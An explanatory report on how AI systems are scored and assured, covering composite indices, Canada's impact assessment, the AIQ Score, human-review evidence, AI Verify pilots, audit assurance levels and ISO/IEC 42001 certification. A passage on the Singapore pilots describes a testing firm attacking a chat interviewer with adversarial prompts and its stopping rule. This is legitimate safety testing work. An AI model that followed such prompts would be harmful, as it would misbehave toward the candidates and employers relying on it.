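The OECD illustrates the problem with two imaginary countries scored on inequality, environmental degradation, income and unemployment. One has the values 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other has 6 throughout. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The geometric mean still lets high scores compensate for low ones, but a very low score needs much higher scores elsewhere to offset it. A company also gains more by raising a low score than by raising a high one by the same amount. If the vendor raises security from 20 to 30, its arithmetic mean goes up by two points, the same as if human oversight rose from 90 to 100. Its geometric mean goes up by about 5.2 points for the security improvement and only about 1.3 for the oversight improvement.

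With a geometric mean, a zero in any area makes the whole score zero, so it matters a lot whether the worst answer on a form is coded as 0 or 1. The minimum rule removes compensation altogether, but it ignores everything except the weakest area. A company with 20 for security and 100 for everything else would tie with one that scored 20 throughout.

The OECD also discusses methods that compare candidates indicator by indicator and record only which one ranks higher on each. It calls these non-compensatory, because the size of a lead or deficit in any area makes no difference. In a simple comparison of this kind, the vendor would beat the rival by four areas to one, and its terrible security would count as only one loss. An employer worried about security therefore can't assume that a method described as "non-compensatory" will keep a vendor with terrible security from ranking first.

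Adding scores also assumes that each area's contribution does not depend on the others. The OECD gives the example of acidifying pollutants, which harm plants more in combination than the sum of their separate effects. Something similar could happen with CV software if poor security lets an applicant manipulate the ranking and poor human oversight means that no recruiter notices. Adding the two low scores would then understate how bad the combination is.

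Uneven profiles like the vendor's may be common in AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, describes recent studies in which training techniques meant to improve one aspect of responsible AI consistently made others worse, with safety, fairness and privacy among the aspects in conflict. If a vendor's new version gains ten points for fairness and loses ten for privacy, an equally weighted arithmetic mean does not change.

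Some designers add exceptions to a simple sum. Ivey Business School's *AI Governance Framework* scores a project as R + S + (1 − C), where R is reversibility, S is stewardship and C is criticality, each between 0 and 1. A fully reversible project scores 2 whether it has maximum criticality and perfect stewardship or zero criticality and no stewardship. The school therefore adds override rules to the formula. An override rule replaces or caps the total when a particular answer is bad enough. For example, the employer could refuse any vendor below 50 for security and rank the rest by their arithmetic mean.

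Another option is to keep the areas separate. *A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability* (Shashoua, 2026) mentions the Prosocial AI Index, which presents a dashboard of 16 coloured cells. A red cell stays visible, but anyone choosing between two vendors must still weigh the cells, probably in their head and without writing down the weights.

### Thresholds and sensitivity analysis

Many tools turn the final number into a grade, a level or a pass. If the employer sets its pass mark at 70, the vendor just passes and the rival fails, although their scores differ by two points. The grade doesn't show how close the result was or the score of 20 for security.

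A designer can test how fragile such a result is by varying the choices behind it. The OECD distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which measures how much the result could change, from sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each choice contributes to that change. It suggests leaving out individual indicators, allowing for errors in the data, filling in missing data in different ways, and trying different methods of rescaling, weighting and combining.

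The vendor's lead fails these tests. It disappears if security's weight rises from the 20 per cent it has under equal weights to more than about 23 per cent, with the other areas sharing the rest equally. Leaving out any one area other than security also puts the rival ahead, with 68 against the vendor's 67.5 or 65, depending on the area. And if the vendor overstated its score by ten points in just one area, its true mean is 68 and the two companies are level. An error of that size is plausible, since the vendor filled in the form itself.

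The OECD recommends documenting such tests and says designers generally report the results as ranks, each with a range. In the employer's case, it would be fair to report that the vendor ranks first or second, depending mainly on how much security matters. In 2008 the OECD found that very few studies of composite indicators considered this uncertainty. It also says a robust score is not necessarily sensible. If none of the five areas covers whether the software picks suitable applicants, changing the weights will not make the score reflect it.

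### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada publishes how it scores its questionnaire for automated decision systems. The 65 risk questions cover six areas, and the points from all six add up to a raw impact score of at most 169.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the 169 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
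| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

A higher raw score is worse. The 41 mitigation questions produce a separate score of up to 77 points, 10 for consultations and 67 for measures such as audit trails and privacy safeguards. The tool deducts 15 per cent from the raw score only if a department earns at least 80 per cent of these points. It then expresses the result, called the current score, as a percentage of the maximum to set the level: Level I up to 25 per cent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75 and Level IV at 76 or more.

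Suppose a system has a raw score of 90, which is 53 per cent of 169 and so Level III. If its department earns 62 mitigation points, just above the 80 per cent threshold, the current score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 points, it stays at Level III. According to the official guidance, carrying out the measures required for a level does not change the level. The two rules are consistent if the deduction applies only to measures already recorded in the answers, since under the guidance a department can change the level only by completing a new assessment.

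The deduction limits how far good safeguards can compensate for risk. A system with the maximum raw score would keep 85 per cent of it and remain at Level IV whatever the department did. No similar limit applies when low scores in some risk areas offset high scores in others. A system could receive all 82 available points for project, decision and impact and still be at Level II if it received none for system, algorithm and data. That profile is unlikely to occur in practice, but it shows how much the level depends on technical facts and data handling, even when the possible harm to people is as large as the form allows.

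The Treasury Board, the ministry responsible for the tool, sets the points. According to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), Treasury Board staff decide how significant each question is relative to the others, and they have adjusted the scoring as they added questions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* had around 57 questions, version 0.10.0 had around 80, and the current version has 106. A score of 30 from an old version therefore may not mean the same as a 30 today.

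The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. The Government of Canada tells staff who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a department that knows little about its system gets a lower risk score. This matters most in the first of the two assessments, when staff know least, and the second should correct some of it.

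### A published case

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists the points for every answer about one system, using version 0.10.0 of the assessment. The department has to recalculate employment-insurance benefits when new information arrives, which has created about 300,000 work items a year since 2013. The department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It can close the cases in which the model predicts no change, and officers can concentrate on the others.

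The raw impact score was 30. The answers about data contributed 18 points, those about impact nine, the reasons for automation two and the type of decision one. The system uses personal information, draws on several data sources and connects to other IT systems, and each of these facts added four points. Those 12 points are more than the total from all the department's answers about the effects on claimants.

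For economic interests the department chose "little to no impact", which added one point. It explained that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90 per cent, and that in the worst case it would wrongly put a claim eligible for a higher benefit in that group. Some claimants could then miss money owed to them. The department lists safeguards, including random manual checks and a recalculation by an officer whenever a client makes an inquiry, so its choice may be reasonable. But the written explanation has no effect on the points, which depend only on the option selected. Asked why the impacts would be brief and reversible, the department pasted in a paragraph about reducing the backlog.

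The mitigation score was 29. The department earned points for measures including an audit trail and ways for clients to challenge decisions and for staff to override the system. It answered no to the questions about consulting outside groups, controlling access permissions and producing reasons for decisions, so it earned no points for those. It also received a point for using the information in a closed system with no connection to any other system, which is hard to reconcile with the four risk points it received for connecting to other IT systems.

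The mitigation score was too low to earn the deduction, so the current score remained 30 and the system was at Level I. It would have been at the same level with no mitigation points. At Level I, the department didn't need peer review, notice to clients or direct human involvement in decisions, but it had to publish a general explanation of how the system works.

IRCC (2023), Canada's immigration department, reported a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35 for one of its systems. This system also received no deduction. It was at Level II, which required the department to consult at least one expert and publish the review or a summary of it. In both cases the raw score alone determined the level, and the 22-point difference between the two raw scores determined whether expert review was required.

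### The AIQ Score

Canada's score measures the risk of one system against fixed bands. The AIQ Score, which the Chicago company AIQA Global (2026) launched in April, rates how well a whole organisation governs its AI. It uses 250 data points and draws on the NIST framework, the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. Chase Malackowski, who developed the method, told Shashoua that the data points form five groups of 50. The groups cover how AI fits the company's strategy, who oversees and answers for it, how robust the technology is, whether its use is responsible and compliant, and how well the company adapts and trains its staff. The scale resembles an IQ scale, with a maximum of 200 and a mean of 100.

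The company defends the score partly by saying it makes companies easier to compare. Boards, investors and insurers have no common measure of AI governance, and an investor would need months to read the policies of 30 insurers. AIQA compares companies only within their own industry and says its method should work for companies with ten employees or 10,000. Malackowski also promises "no black box" and says anyone applying the same model to a company's systems of two years ago should get the same rating. These would be advantages over an unexplained grade. The OECD says users often misinterpret composite indexes because they can't see how the numbers are calculated.

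A mean of 100 can arise in two ways. AIQA could give up to 0.8 points for each data point, for a maximum of 200. A score of 100 would then mean half the available points, and the average company would score 100 only if it happened to earn exactly half. Or AIQA could scale the results so that the average is 100, as IQ testers do. The comparison with IQ and the separation by industry suggest this second method. The score would then show a company's position relative to others, and the reader would also need to know the spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a company with 120 is ahead of about 98 per cent of its industry when the standard deviation is 10, but only about 69 per cent when it is 40.

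A relative score cannot by itself show that a company meets a fixed standard. Suppose a standard requires a company to satisfy 150 of the 250 data points. A company that satisfies 120 would fail, but it would still score above the mean if the industry average were 100. If the average were 180, a company could pass with 160 and score below the mean. If every company in an industry then satisfied 20 more data points, their governance would improve but their scores would not. To show both how a company compares with its industry and whether it meets the standard, AIQA would have to report the fixed result separately, for example as the number of requirements met in each group. AIQA's disclaimer says that scores do not constitute regulatory compliance.

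Ocean Tomo's *AI Washing and the Imperative for Board Governance* compares metrics like the AIQ Score to internal controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on corporate financial reporting. AIQA's chairman co-founded Ocean Tomo. The comparison doesn't suit a relative score, because the law requires management to conclude whether its controls over financial reporting are effective, regardless of how they compare with competitors' controls.

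Keeping scores reproducible is also difficult if the mean must always be 100. If AIQA recalculates the average every year, a company that changes nothing will lose points as others improve. If AIQA keeps the average of the launch year, an unchanged company keeps its score, but the mean will drift away from 100. Either method can work if AIQA states the date of the comparison group with each score. Reproducing a score proves only that the calculation is consistent, not that different assessors would record the same 250 data points.

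Compensation could be a problem here too. If AIQA adds the five groups with equal weight, each is worth 40 points. A company could then score zero in the responsible AI and compliance group and still get 160, which would seem outstanding to anyone who reads it like an IQ score. Reporting a score for each group would reveal the gap.

Malackowski also told Shashoua that AIQA hopes eventually to produce "shadow" ratings of every listed company from public disclosures. Much of the score would then depend on how AIQA treats missing data. If it counts an undisclosed practice as absent, the rating partly measures how much a company publishes, but if it counts the practice as average, companies with poor practices score better by not disclosing them.

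In November 2026 AIQA Global added a seal for products, which it announced in *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026). A seal is either present or absent, so it carries even less information than a score. If the CV-screening vendor displayed one, the employer would need to know which requirements the product had to meet, and whether a security score of 20 would have disqualified it.

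## What evidence stands behind an answer

A score can be no more reliable than the answers it is based on. The vendor of the CV-ranking software has written "A human reviews every rejection" on the employer's questionnaire. The employer cares about this answer more than most others, because a person who looks properly at each rejected application could catch many of the software's mistakes.

The claim that a person reviews every rejection could mean only that somebody clicks "confirm" before each email goes out, or that the person also reads the application and would overturn a wrong rejection. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, wants the second kind of review. Under *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, reviewers need enough knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge a decision.

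### From assertion to walk-through

A tick on a form shows that someone at the vendor was willing to claim that reviewing takes place, but it is hardly evidence that any does. The employer can still write the claim into the contract and complain later if it turns out to be false.

The vendor could attach its policy on human oversight. The employer can then see who is responsible for reviews and judge whether the rules make sense. For example, the policy might require recruiters to get a manager's approval to overturn a rejection, which would discourage them from trying. But a policy doesn't prove that anyone follows it, and the vendor may have written it the day before submitting it.

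The assessor interviews the people who do the reviewing. These are mostly recruiters at the vendor's customers, so a call with the vendor's compliance officer isn't enough. A recruiter might admit to approving rejections fifty at a time on busy days, which no policy would mention. But people tend to describe what they ought to do, and the vendor may have chosen which customer the assessor talks to. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents US audit firms, tells auditors that asking management is not enough on its own.

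In a walk-through, the assessor watches one application go through each step, from upload to rejection email. This can show that the software waits for a person before rejecting anyone, and that the recruiter can open the CV from the same screen. But it covers only one case, and the recruiter knows someone is watching.

### Design and operating effectiveness

Auditors distinguish between the design of a control and its operation. In the United States, audits of companies' controls over financial reporting follow *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the body that oversees auditors of listed companies. A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch the error when competent people carry it out as intended. It has operating effectiveness if people did carry it out that way over a period. The two types of SOC 2 report, which accountants write about service companies, differ in the same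 way. If recruiters can see the software's score but not the CV, the control is badly designed, however carefully they follow it. If they can open the CV but have no time to read it, the design may be fine while the operation fails.

Policies and walk-throughs are mainly evidence about design. To judge operation, the assessor needs records from a period, and the assessor has to pick them. Suppose one customer rejected 10,000 applicants in six months and nobody reviewed 5 per cent of those rejections. The chance that a random sample of n rejections contains none of the unreviewed ones is about

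0.95ⁿ

An assessor who samples 25 records misses the problem 28 per cent of the time. Sampling 60 records reduces that to 5 per cent. Sampling only works if the list of rejections is complete. If the software rejects some applicants automatically and never puts them on the review list, no sample from that list will include them.

The content of the records matters at least as much as their number. According to the Center for Audit Quality, verifying that somebody signed off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" of the control's effectiveness. Auditors typically look for evidence of what the reviewer did to find and investigate anything unusual, and what they concluded. For the recruiters, this could be their notes, their reasons for upholding a rejection, and the time they spent, which can indicate how thorough the reviews were. If recruiters spent 20 hours in total on the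 10,000 rejections, they averaged about seven seconds each.

Under the State of Oregon's *Human in the Loop Documentation*, an existing approval, such as a signed-off document or a closed ticket, is enough evidence of human review in many cases, and a separate review log is optional. That seems reasonable for the low-risk internal uses the state gives as an example, but it would be a poor standard for rejecting job applicants.

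Even detailed records may not show whether reviewers catch mistakes. If the recruiters overturned none of the 10,000 rejections, the software may have been right every time, or the recruiters may have missed every error. It's impossible to tell from the log, because nobody has established which applicants were qualified.

### Testing the reviewers

An outside assessor can test whether human review works by planting mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes studies in which people oversee a system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override them correctly. For the CV software, an assessor could put 50 strong applications in the rejected pile and count how many the recruiters catch. Catching 45 would show that the review works well against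 mistakes of that kind, while catching only five would show that it hardly works, even if all 50 sign-offs were in order.

Langer and co-authors discuss Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring. A checklist for this article might include an item on whether overseers know that they tend to trust the system too much. Such items are cheap to check, but an organisation can satisfy them all without the oversight working. Testing whether oversight works is expensive and requires people trained in running user studies, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, for example after each software update or change of staff.

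Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test if the results aren't clear enough. That saves money, but a vendor that writes good answers will produce clear results on any checklist. It would be safer to decide what to test based on how much harm a failure could do.

Australian government agencies already have such a duty under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 27*, which requires "controllability testing to verify human oversight and control". An agency could read this as checking that the override button works, which is much easier than checking that people press it at the right moment.

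### AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify combines document checks with tests of the software. It is one of the tools that Kaye and Dixon criticised for using SHAP. Two government agencies launched it in 2022, and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of one of those agencies, extended it to generative AI in May 2025.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 106 checks under 11 principles. Each check lists a desired outcome, a process for achieving it and the evidence expected. The user answers "yes", "no" or "N/A" and can add an explanation. An outsider can verify these answers more easily than most answers to ALTAI because the expected evidence is specified.

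Nine of the checks concern human agency and oversight, and all nine rely on documents as evidence. One requires the company to define the human's role in overseeing the system, and a passage in a procedure manual could be enough. Another is closer to practice and calls for instances in which people overrode a generative system's decisions. The most useful check for the vendor's claim falls under a different principle, reproducibility, and calls for logs that include whether a human accepted or rejected the system's recommendations. An assessor could sample these logs, but a company can answer "yes" simply because it has them, regardless of what they contain.

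The technical tests come in a software toolkit. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *How it works*, the user loads a model file and the toolkit runs black-box tests on it, feeding in data and examining the outputs without looking inside the model. These tests cover fairness, explainability and robustness, three of the 11 principles. They don't assess the recruiters, because the toolkit tests only the model.

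The results in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* cover both the system's performance and documentary evidence of processes "designed to achieve the desired outcomes". For human oversight, this evidence mostly shows how the oversight was designed. The foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) offers the framework for "self or independent assessment", so an employer who receives a report has to ask who completed the checks.

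### What the Singapore pilots found

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and its parent agency began to pair companies that used generative AI with outside testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* covers 17 applications and 16 testers. The applications had to be live or about to go live, and the testers examined whole applications rather than the language models underneath. The tests did not cover compliance with processes, although 12 of the 17 applications had a human in the loop.

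The testers rarely used ready-made sets of test questions, except to check for harmful content in applications open to the public. None of them had suitable data, so people and AI systems had to create realistic and hostile examples for each use. The testers mostly relied on human reviewers or another language model to judge the outputs. A model can mark far more answers than people, but the AI Verify Foundation warns that it needs careful design and calibration against human judgement. The foundation also recommends testing intermediate steps, since a final output may not show where an error began.

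A permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Under the rules in the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), participants publish their methods but not the test results, which stay confidential to the two firms. Other companies can therefore learn from these case studies how to test a product, but buyers can't use them to judge how well the product did.

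One of the AI Verify Foundation's 2026 case studies covers Savos, a product much like the vendor's. Made by the Singapore company impress.ai, Savos scores CVs and interviews candidates by chat. The testing firm Asenion attacked the chat interviewer with prompts meant to make it misbehave. For each type of risk, Asenion stopped at the first success, because one success counted as high risk. Otherwise it continued until it could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of attacks would succeed. By the usual formula, this takes 299 failed attacks in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The 1 per cent limit applies only to attacks like the ones Asenion tried, and a new kind could succeed on the first attempt.

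Asenion tested the scores for bias by using invented CVs from a library of 50,000 to calculate impact ratios, the comparison behind the four-fifths rule. It also made a set of CVs that matched the make-up of Singapore's population. The work took about 100 hours at impress.ai and 120 at Asenion, spread over four months. Some of that time went into custom code, because impress.ai had not built the features for outside testing.

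Recruiters receive the CV scores, but the chat interviewer runs without a human in the loop. An assessor who checked human review only for the scores would miss that gap. One lesson in the case study is that "compliance does not equal trust & safety". The case study proposes a bigger budget for further tests, which would also benefit a testing firm.

### A prototype tried on two systems

Kim and colleagues, who define assurance differently from accountants, tried to examine process and outcomes together. Their prototype has four components. A responsibility matrix sets out how involved each group, from leaders and developers to end-users and affected communities, is at each stage of a system's life. An interview protocol lists questions for each group. The assessor then uses a maturity matrix to grade the process and the outcome separately, from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading", on many topics.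 The fourth component is a template for the final report. Besides interviewing people, the assessor is meant to collect data, code, models and documentation.

The whole system receives one of four grades, and it gets the lowest if assessors have too little access to evaluate it. This handles missing information better than Canada's rule, which has a department pick the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a risk question. Parts of the matrix are less convincing. For example, on whether a system fits existing business processes, a team reaches the top level if it has "considered" the matter and has approval. The level below is worded almost identically but adds that there is "some room for improvement", so two careful assessors could easily disagree about which level applies.

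Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm and a system for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. They interviewed four people at the firm and seven at the agency, and the interviews revealed problems that a form would probably miss. Managers at the firm had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that it was feasible. One designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know what effect the model had on people but had no way to find out.

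But the researchers relied on interviews and did not collect data, performance records or documents from either system, so the trials hardly tested the half of the prototype that concerns outcomes. The firm had already retired the tagging tool, and staff had left both organisations, taking knowledge with them. One person at the housing agency found it hard to answer questions about work done long before. The researchers also used the first case to develop the maturity matrix and then applied the matrix to that same case, so a good fit there is weaker evidence that the matrix works. Nobody from the communities affected by the housing system took part.

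Six experts then gave their opinions. Three had experience at large financial companies, two worked in car manufacturing, and one worked for a non-profit. The researchers found them through their own contacts and those contacts' recommendations. The experts saw a ten-minute presentation and commented on how the prototype would probably work, without using it. Most thought it was sound, but three expected differences in assessors' skills and judgements to cause errors. One could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

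Kim and colleagues, whose funders included a centre sponsored by the accountancy firm PwC, call this evidence exploratory. They say researchers would need a randomised study over several years to establish that the prototype improves AI systems. The trials show that interviews can uncover serious problems, but not how often the prototype would pass a bad system, which an employer relying on the grade needs to know. Most competing tools have no stronger evidence behind them. An earlier review found that about two-thirds of responsible-AI tools offered no evidence that they worked.

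### How access limits the conclusion

An assessor can't draw conclusions about anything the company doesn't let it examine. In another of the AI Verify Foundation's 2026 case studies, the testing firm AIDX examined a feature of the job site JobStreet that tells candidates how well they fit an advertisement. AIDX created about 5,000 candidate profiles for the bias tests, but JobStreet's owner, SEEK, ran them through the system and sent back the outputs as files. The findings therefore depend on SEEK having tested the system its users see and returned every output. There is no sign that it did otherwise, but AIDX would have had difficulty noticing. The tests did not cover the component that decides which candidates qualify for the feature, so they would not have detected any bias there.

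*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such limits explicit. It focuses on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but the reasoning applies to smaller companies too.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, some internal information, written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
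| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
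| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels describe confidence in the conclusion, so an auditor could reach AAL-3 and be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's statements at face value, and a typical favourable conclusion is that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a particular danger. At AAL-2, the auditor could report having repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure for one deployment. That confirmation is some evidence of operating effectiveness, but only for that deployment.

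For the CV vendor, something like AAL-1 would give the assessor a few weeks with a test account and a signed statement about human review. The assessor could then report that the software never rejected anyone in the test without a person clicking. The assessor would need access to customers' logs and recruiters, as at AAL-2, to report what happens when customers use the software. Neither level would be enough if the employer suspected the vendor of forging the logs.

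Brundage and colleagues also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the whole. A company may show the auditor its safest system while riskier ones run elsewhere. It may also change a setting after the audit. If the vendor lets customers switch on automatic rejection, a favourable finding about the standard settings could soon be out of date. More access reduces this risk, but the auditor also has to keep checking, or at least state which changes would invalidate the conclusion.

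Audits get much more expensive at higher assurance levels. With very high uncertainty, Brundage and colleagues estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and were unsure about the top two levels, which they thought would be feasible in 2027 at the earliest. A small software vendor could afford only a much less expensive audit, but its systems are simpler, and a few dozen well-chosen records might answer the employer's question.

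### How much a pass is worth

In the earlier example with invented numbers, half of vendors are sound, and sound vendors pass either kind of assessment 95 per cent of the time. Weak vendors pass a self-assessment 80 per cent of the time and an outside audit 20 per cent of the time. Passing a self-assessment therefore raises the employer's estimate of the chance that a vendor is sound from 50 to 54 per cent, while passing an audit raises it to 83 per cent.

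With the same numbers, failing the self-assessment is more informative than passing it. Five of 100 sound vendors fail, compared with 20 of 100 weak ones, so a failure lowers the employer's estimate of the chance that a vendor is sound from 50 to 20 per cent. Adding a self-assessment to an audit helps very little. If the two results are independent, about 90 sound vendors and 16 weak ones pass both, which raises the estimate from 83 per cent after passing the audit alone to 85 per cent.

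The chance that a vendor that passes is sound also depends on how common sound vendors are. If only 40 of 200 vendors are sound, 38 of those 40 pass the audit, along with 32 of the 160 weak ones. A vendor that passes then has a 54 per cent chance of being sound, the same as one that passes a self-assessment when half of vendors are sound.

The 20 per cent figure depends on what the auditor does. Suppose that weak vendors are those whose customers leave 5 per cent of rejections unreviewed. An auditor who samples 31 rejections, and fails the vendor if any of them lacks a review, will pass about 20 per cent of the weak vendors. If recruiters at the weak vendors' customers instead sign every rejection without reading the application, and the auditor checks only for signatures, all 100 weak vendors will pass. A pass then leaves the employer's belief at 49 per cent, slightly lower than before the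 audit.

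## What consultancies and auditors sell: reviews, certificates and attestation reports

The vendor of the CV-ranking software now wants to send the employer something better than a self-assessment, and many firms sell services for this. PwC (2025), one of the four largest accounting firms, launched a service called Assurance for AI that offers "independent assurance and other related services". KPMG, another of the four, sells risk assessments, reviews of the design and effectiveness of controls, and hands-on testing of AI systems, according to Accounting Today's *Tech news*. These descriptions don't show whether the services work, and they group very different services under one name. "Other related services" could include consulting, which isn't assurance, so the employer needs to know which service the vendor bought.

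### From scoping to the outside audit

A typical engagement begins with a consultancy, months before an auditor arrives. The consultancy and the vendor first agree on an engagement letter, which sets out which systems the consultancy will examine, against which requirements, and what it will deliver. Under the letter, usually only the vendor may use or rely on the work, and the consultancy's liability is limited, often to the fee or a multiple of it. If the vendor pays $40,000 and then loses a $2 million contract because the consultancy missed something obvious, a limit equal to the fee would let the vendor recover at most 2 per cent of the loss. The employer didn't sign the letter and would normally recover nothing. Such limits generally don't protect a firm that commits fraud, and countries differ on when an outsider can sue.

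The next step is a self-assessment workshop, in which a consultant goes through a questionnaire with the product manager, an engineer, a lawyer and perhaps someone from sales, and writes down their answers. Some firms sell software for this step. The research and advisory company Gartner, for example, offers the *AI Controls Assessment*, an online self-assessment against the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The client gets maturity scores and a list of gaps, and can go over them with a Gartner expert. Gartner tells clients that they can then "confidently communicate your security assurance to senior stakeholders". Accountants would not call this assurance, because no independent practitioner has tested the answers.

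The consultancy then compares the answers with the requirements and writes a gap analysis. For the CV vendor, it might report that nobody has assessed how the ranking affects rejected applicants, or that customers can switch on automatic rejection without the vendor noticing. The employer would learn a lot from this document, but the vendor usually needs the consultancy's consent to share it, and the consultancy may first ask the employer to sign a letter agreeing not to rely on it.

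The vendor's managers turn the gaps into a remediation plan, often with the consultancy's help. The plan is the vendor's own document, so outsiders can treat it only as a statement of intent. *AIUC-1, independent AI agent certification*, a service page from a small consultancy called The Trust Builders, offers a plan with "owners, dates, and effort". The consultancy then helps write policies and set up evidence collection, and it describes the division of labour as "AI drafts, experts review". The policies may be good, but the vendor could meet a requirement to have a policy before anyone on its staff has read it.

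Before the audit, the consultancy may hold a rehearsal, called a readiness review, and tell the vendor whether it would probably pass. The auditor is free to disagree with this advice. A certification body can also do a limited version itself. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for bodies that certify AI management systems, permits a check solely to settle the scope and find out whether the client is ready (ISO, 2025). The certification body may not turn this check into advice or use it to justify a shorter audit.

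The work described so far is first-party, because the consultancy acts on the vendor's behalf. In the outside audit, an independent firm examines the evidence and reaches its own conclusion. The consultancy may still attend. The Trust Builders, for example, offers to sit beside clients in audit interviews, which probably calms nervous staff but also makes engineers less likely to admit they skipped a test. The auditor produces either a certificate, which the vendor can show to anyone, or a report that only certain readers may use. Auditors limit their liability too, in the contract and by stating in the report what they did not examine.

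### ISO/IEC 42001 certification

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to run an AI management system. ISO defines this as the connected parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives for AI, plus the processes for achieving them. The organisation has to assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people and society, audit itself, have top management review the results, and correct what goes wrong. The standard's annex contains 38 controls, according to *Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023 · Edition 2026.1* (2026), an online chart of the certification cycle. They include keeping event logs and recording where data came from. In a document called the statement of applicability, the organisation must justify its decision to adopt or leave out each control.

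The organisation also decides the scope of its management system, and the certification body audits only within that scope. The certificate lists the activities, products or sites it covers. For example, Amazon Web Services announced its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024. It covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe, so customers using the company's other AI services could not rely on it for those services.

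Companies often mention certificates without stating their scope. KPMG (2026) refers to "its recent ISO 42001 certification" in announcing a different certificate for one of its products, but that phrase doesn't show which parts of a very large firm the ISO certificate covers. The CV vendor could properly obtain a certificate for the team that builds its interview-scheduling assistant and leave out the ranking model. The employer should therefore read the certificate's scope first.

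In Stage 1 of the audit, the auditors mainly read documents, such as the risk assessments, the statement of applicability and the results of the internal audit, and decide whether the organisation is ready for Stage 2. In Stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow the processes. At the CV vendor, they might pick three model releases and ask for the impact assessment, test results and sign-off for each.

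If the auditors find a major nonconformity, such as no impact assessments at all, the vendor must correct it before getting the certificate. For a minor one, such as a single missing sign-off, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance visit at least once a year and a recertification audit before it expires. Surveillance visits are shorter and needn't cover the whole system. A vendor that ships a new model every month will release about a dozen between annual visits, and the auditors will probably examine the records for only a few.

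### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of certification bodies

Certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers' competence and impartiality. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI to the general rules for certification bodies in ISO/IEC 17021-1. BSI, Britain's standards body, also sells certification. Its *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) gives the market's newness as the reason for setting specific competence criteria.

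Most of the detail below comes from the final draft. It requires a certification body to define what its people must know about AI techniques, legal obligations and the client's line of business. This includes the auditors, those who choose the audit team and those who decide on the certificate. The certification body can assemble a team if no one person has all this knowledge. For the CV vendor, the team would need to understand language processing and recruitment. An annex on audit time starts from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, which makes it harder for a certification body to win customers by offering a one-day audit.

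A certification body must not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also must not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them inspections. During an audit, it may point out room for improvement but must not recommend a specific solution. For instance, an auditor could tell the vendor that its bias tests ignore age, but not which testing software to buy.

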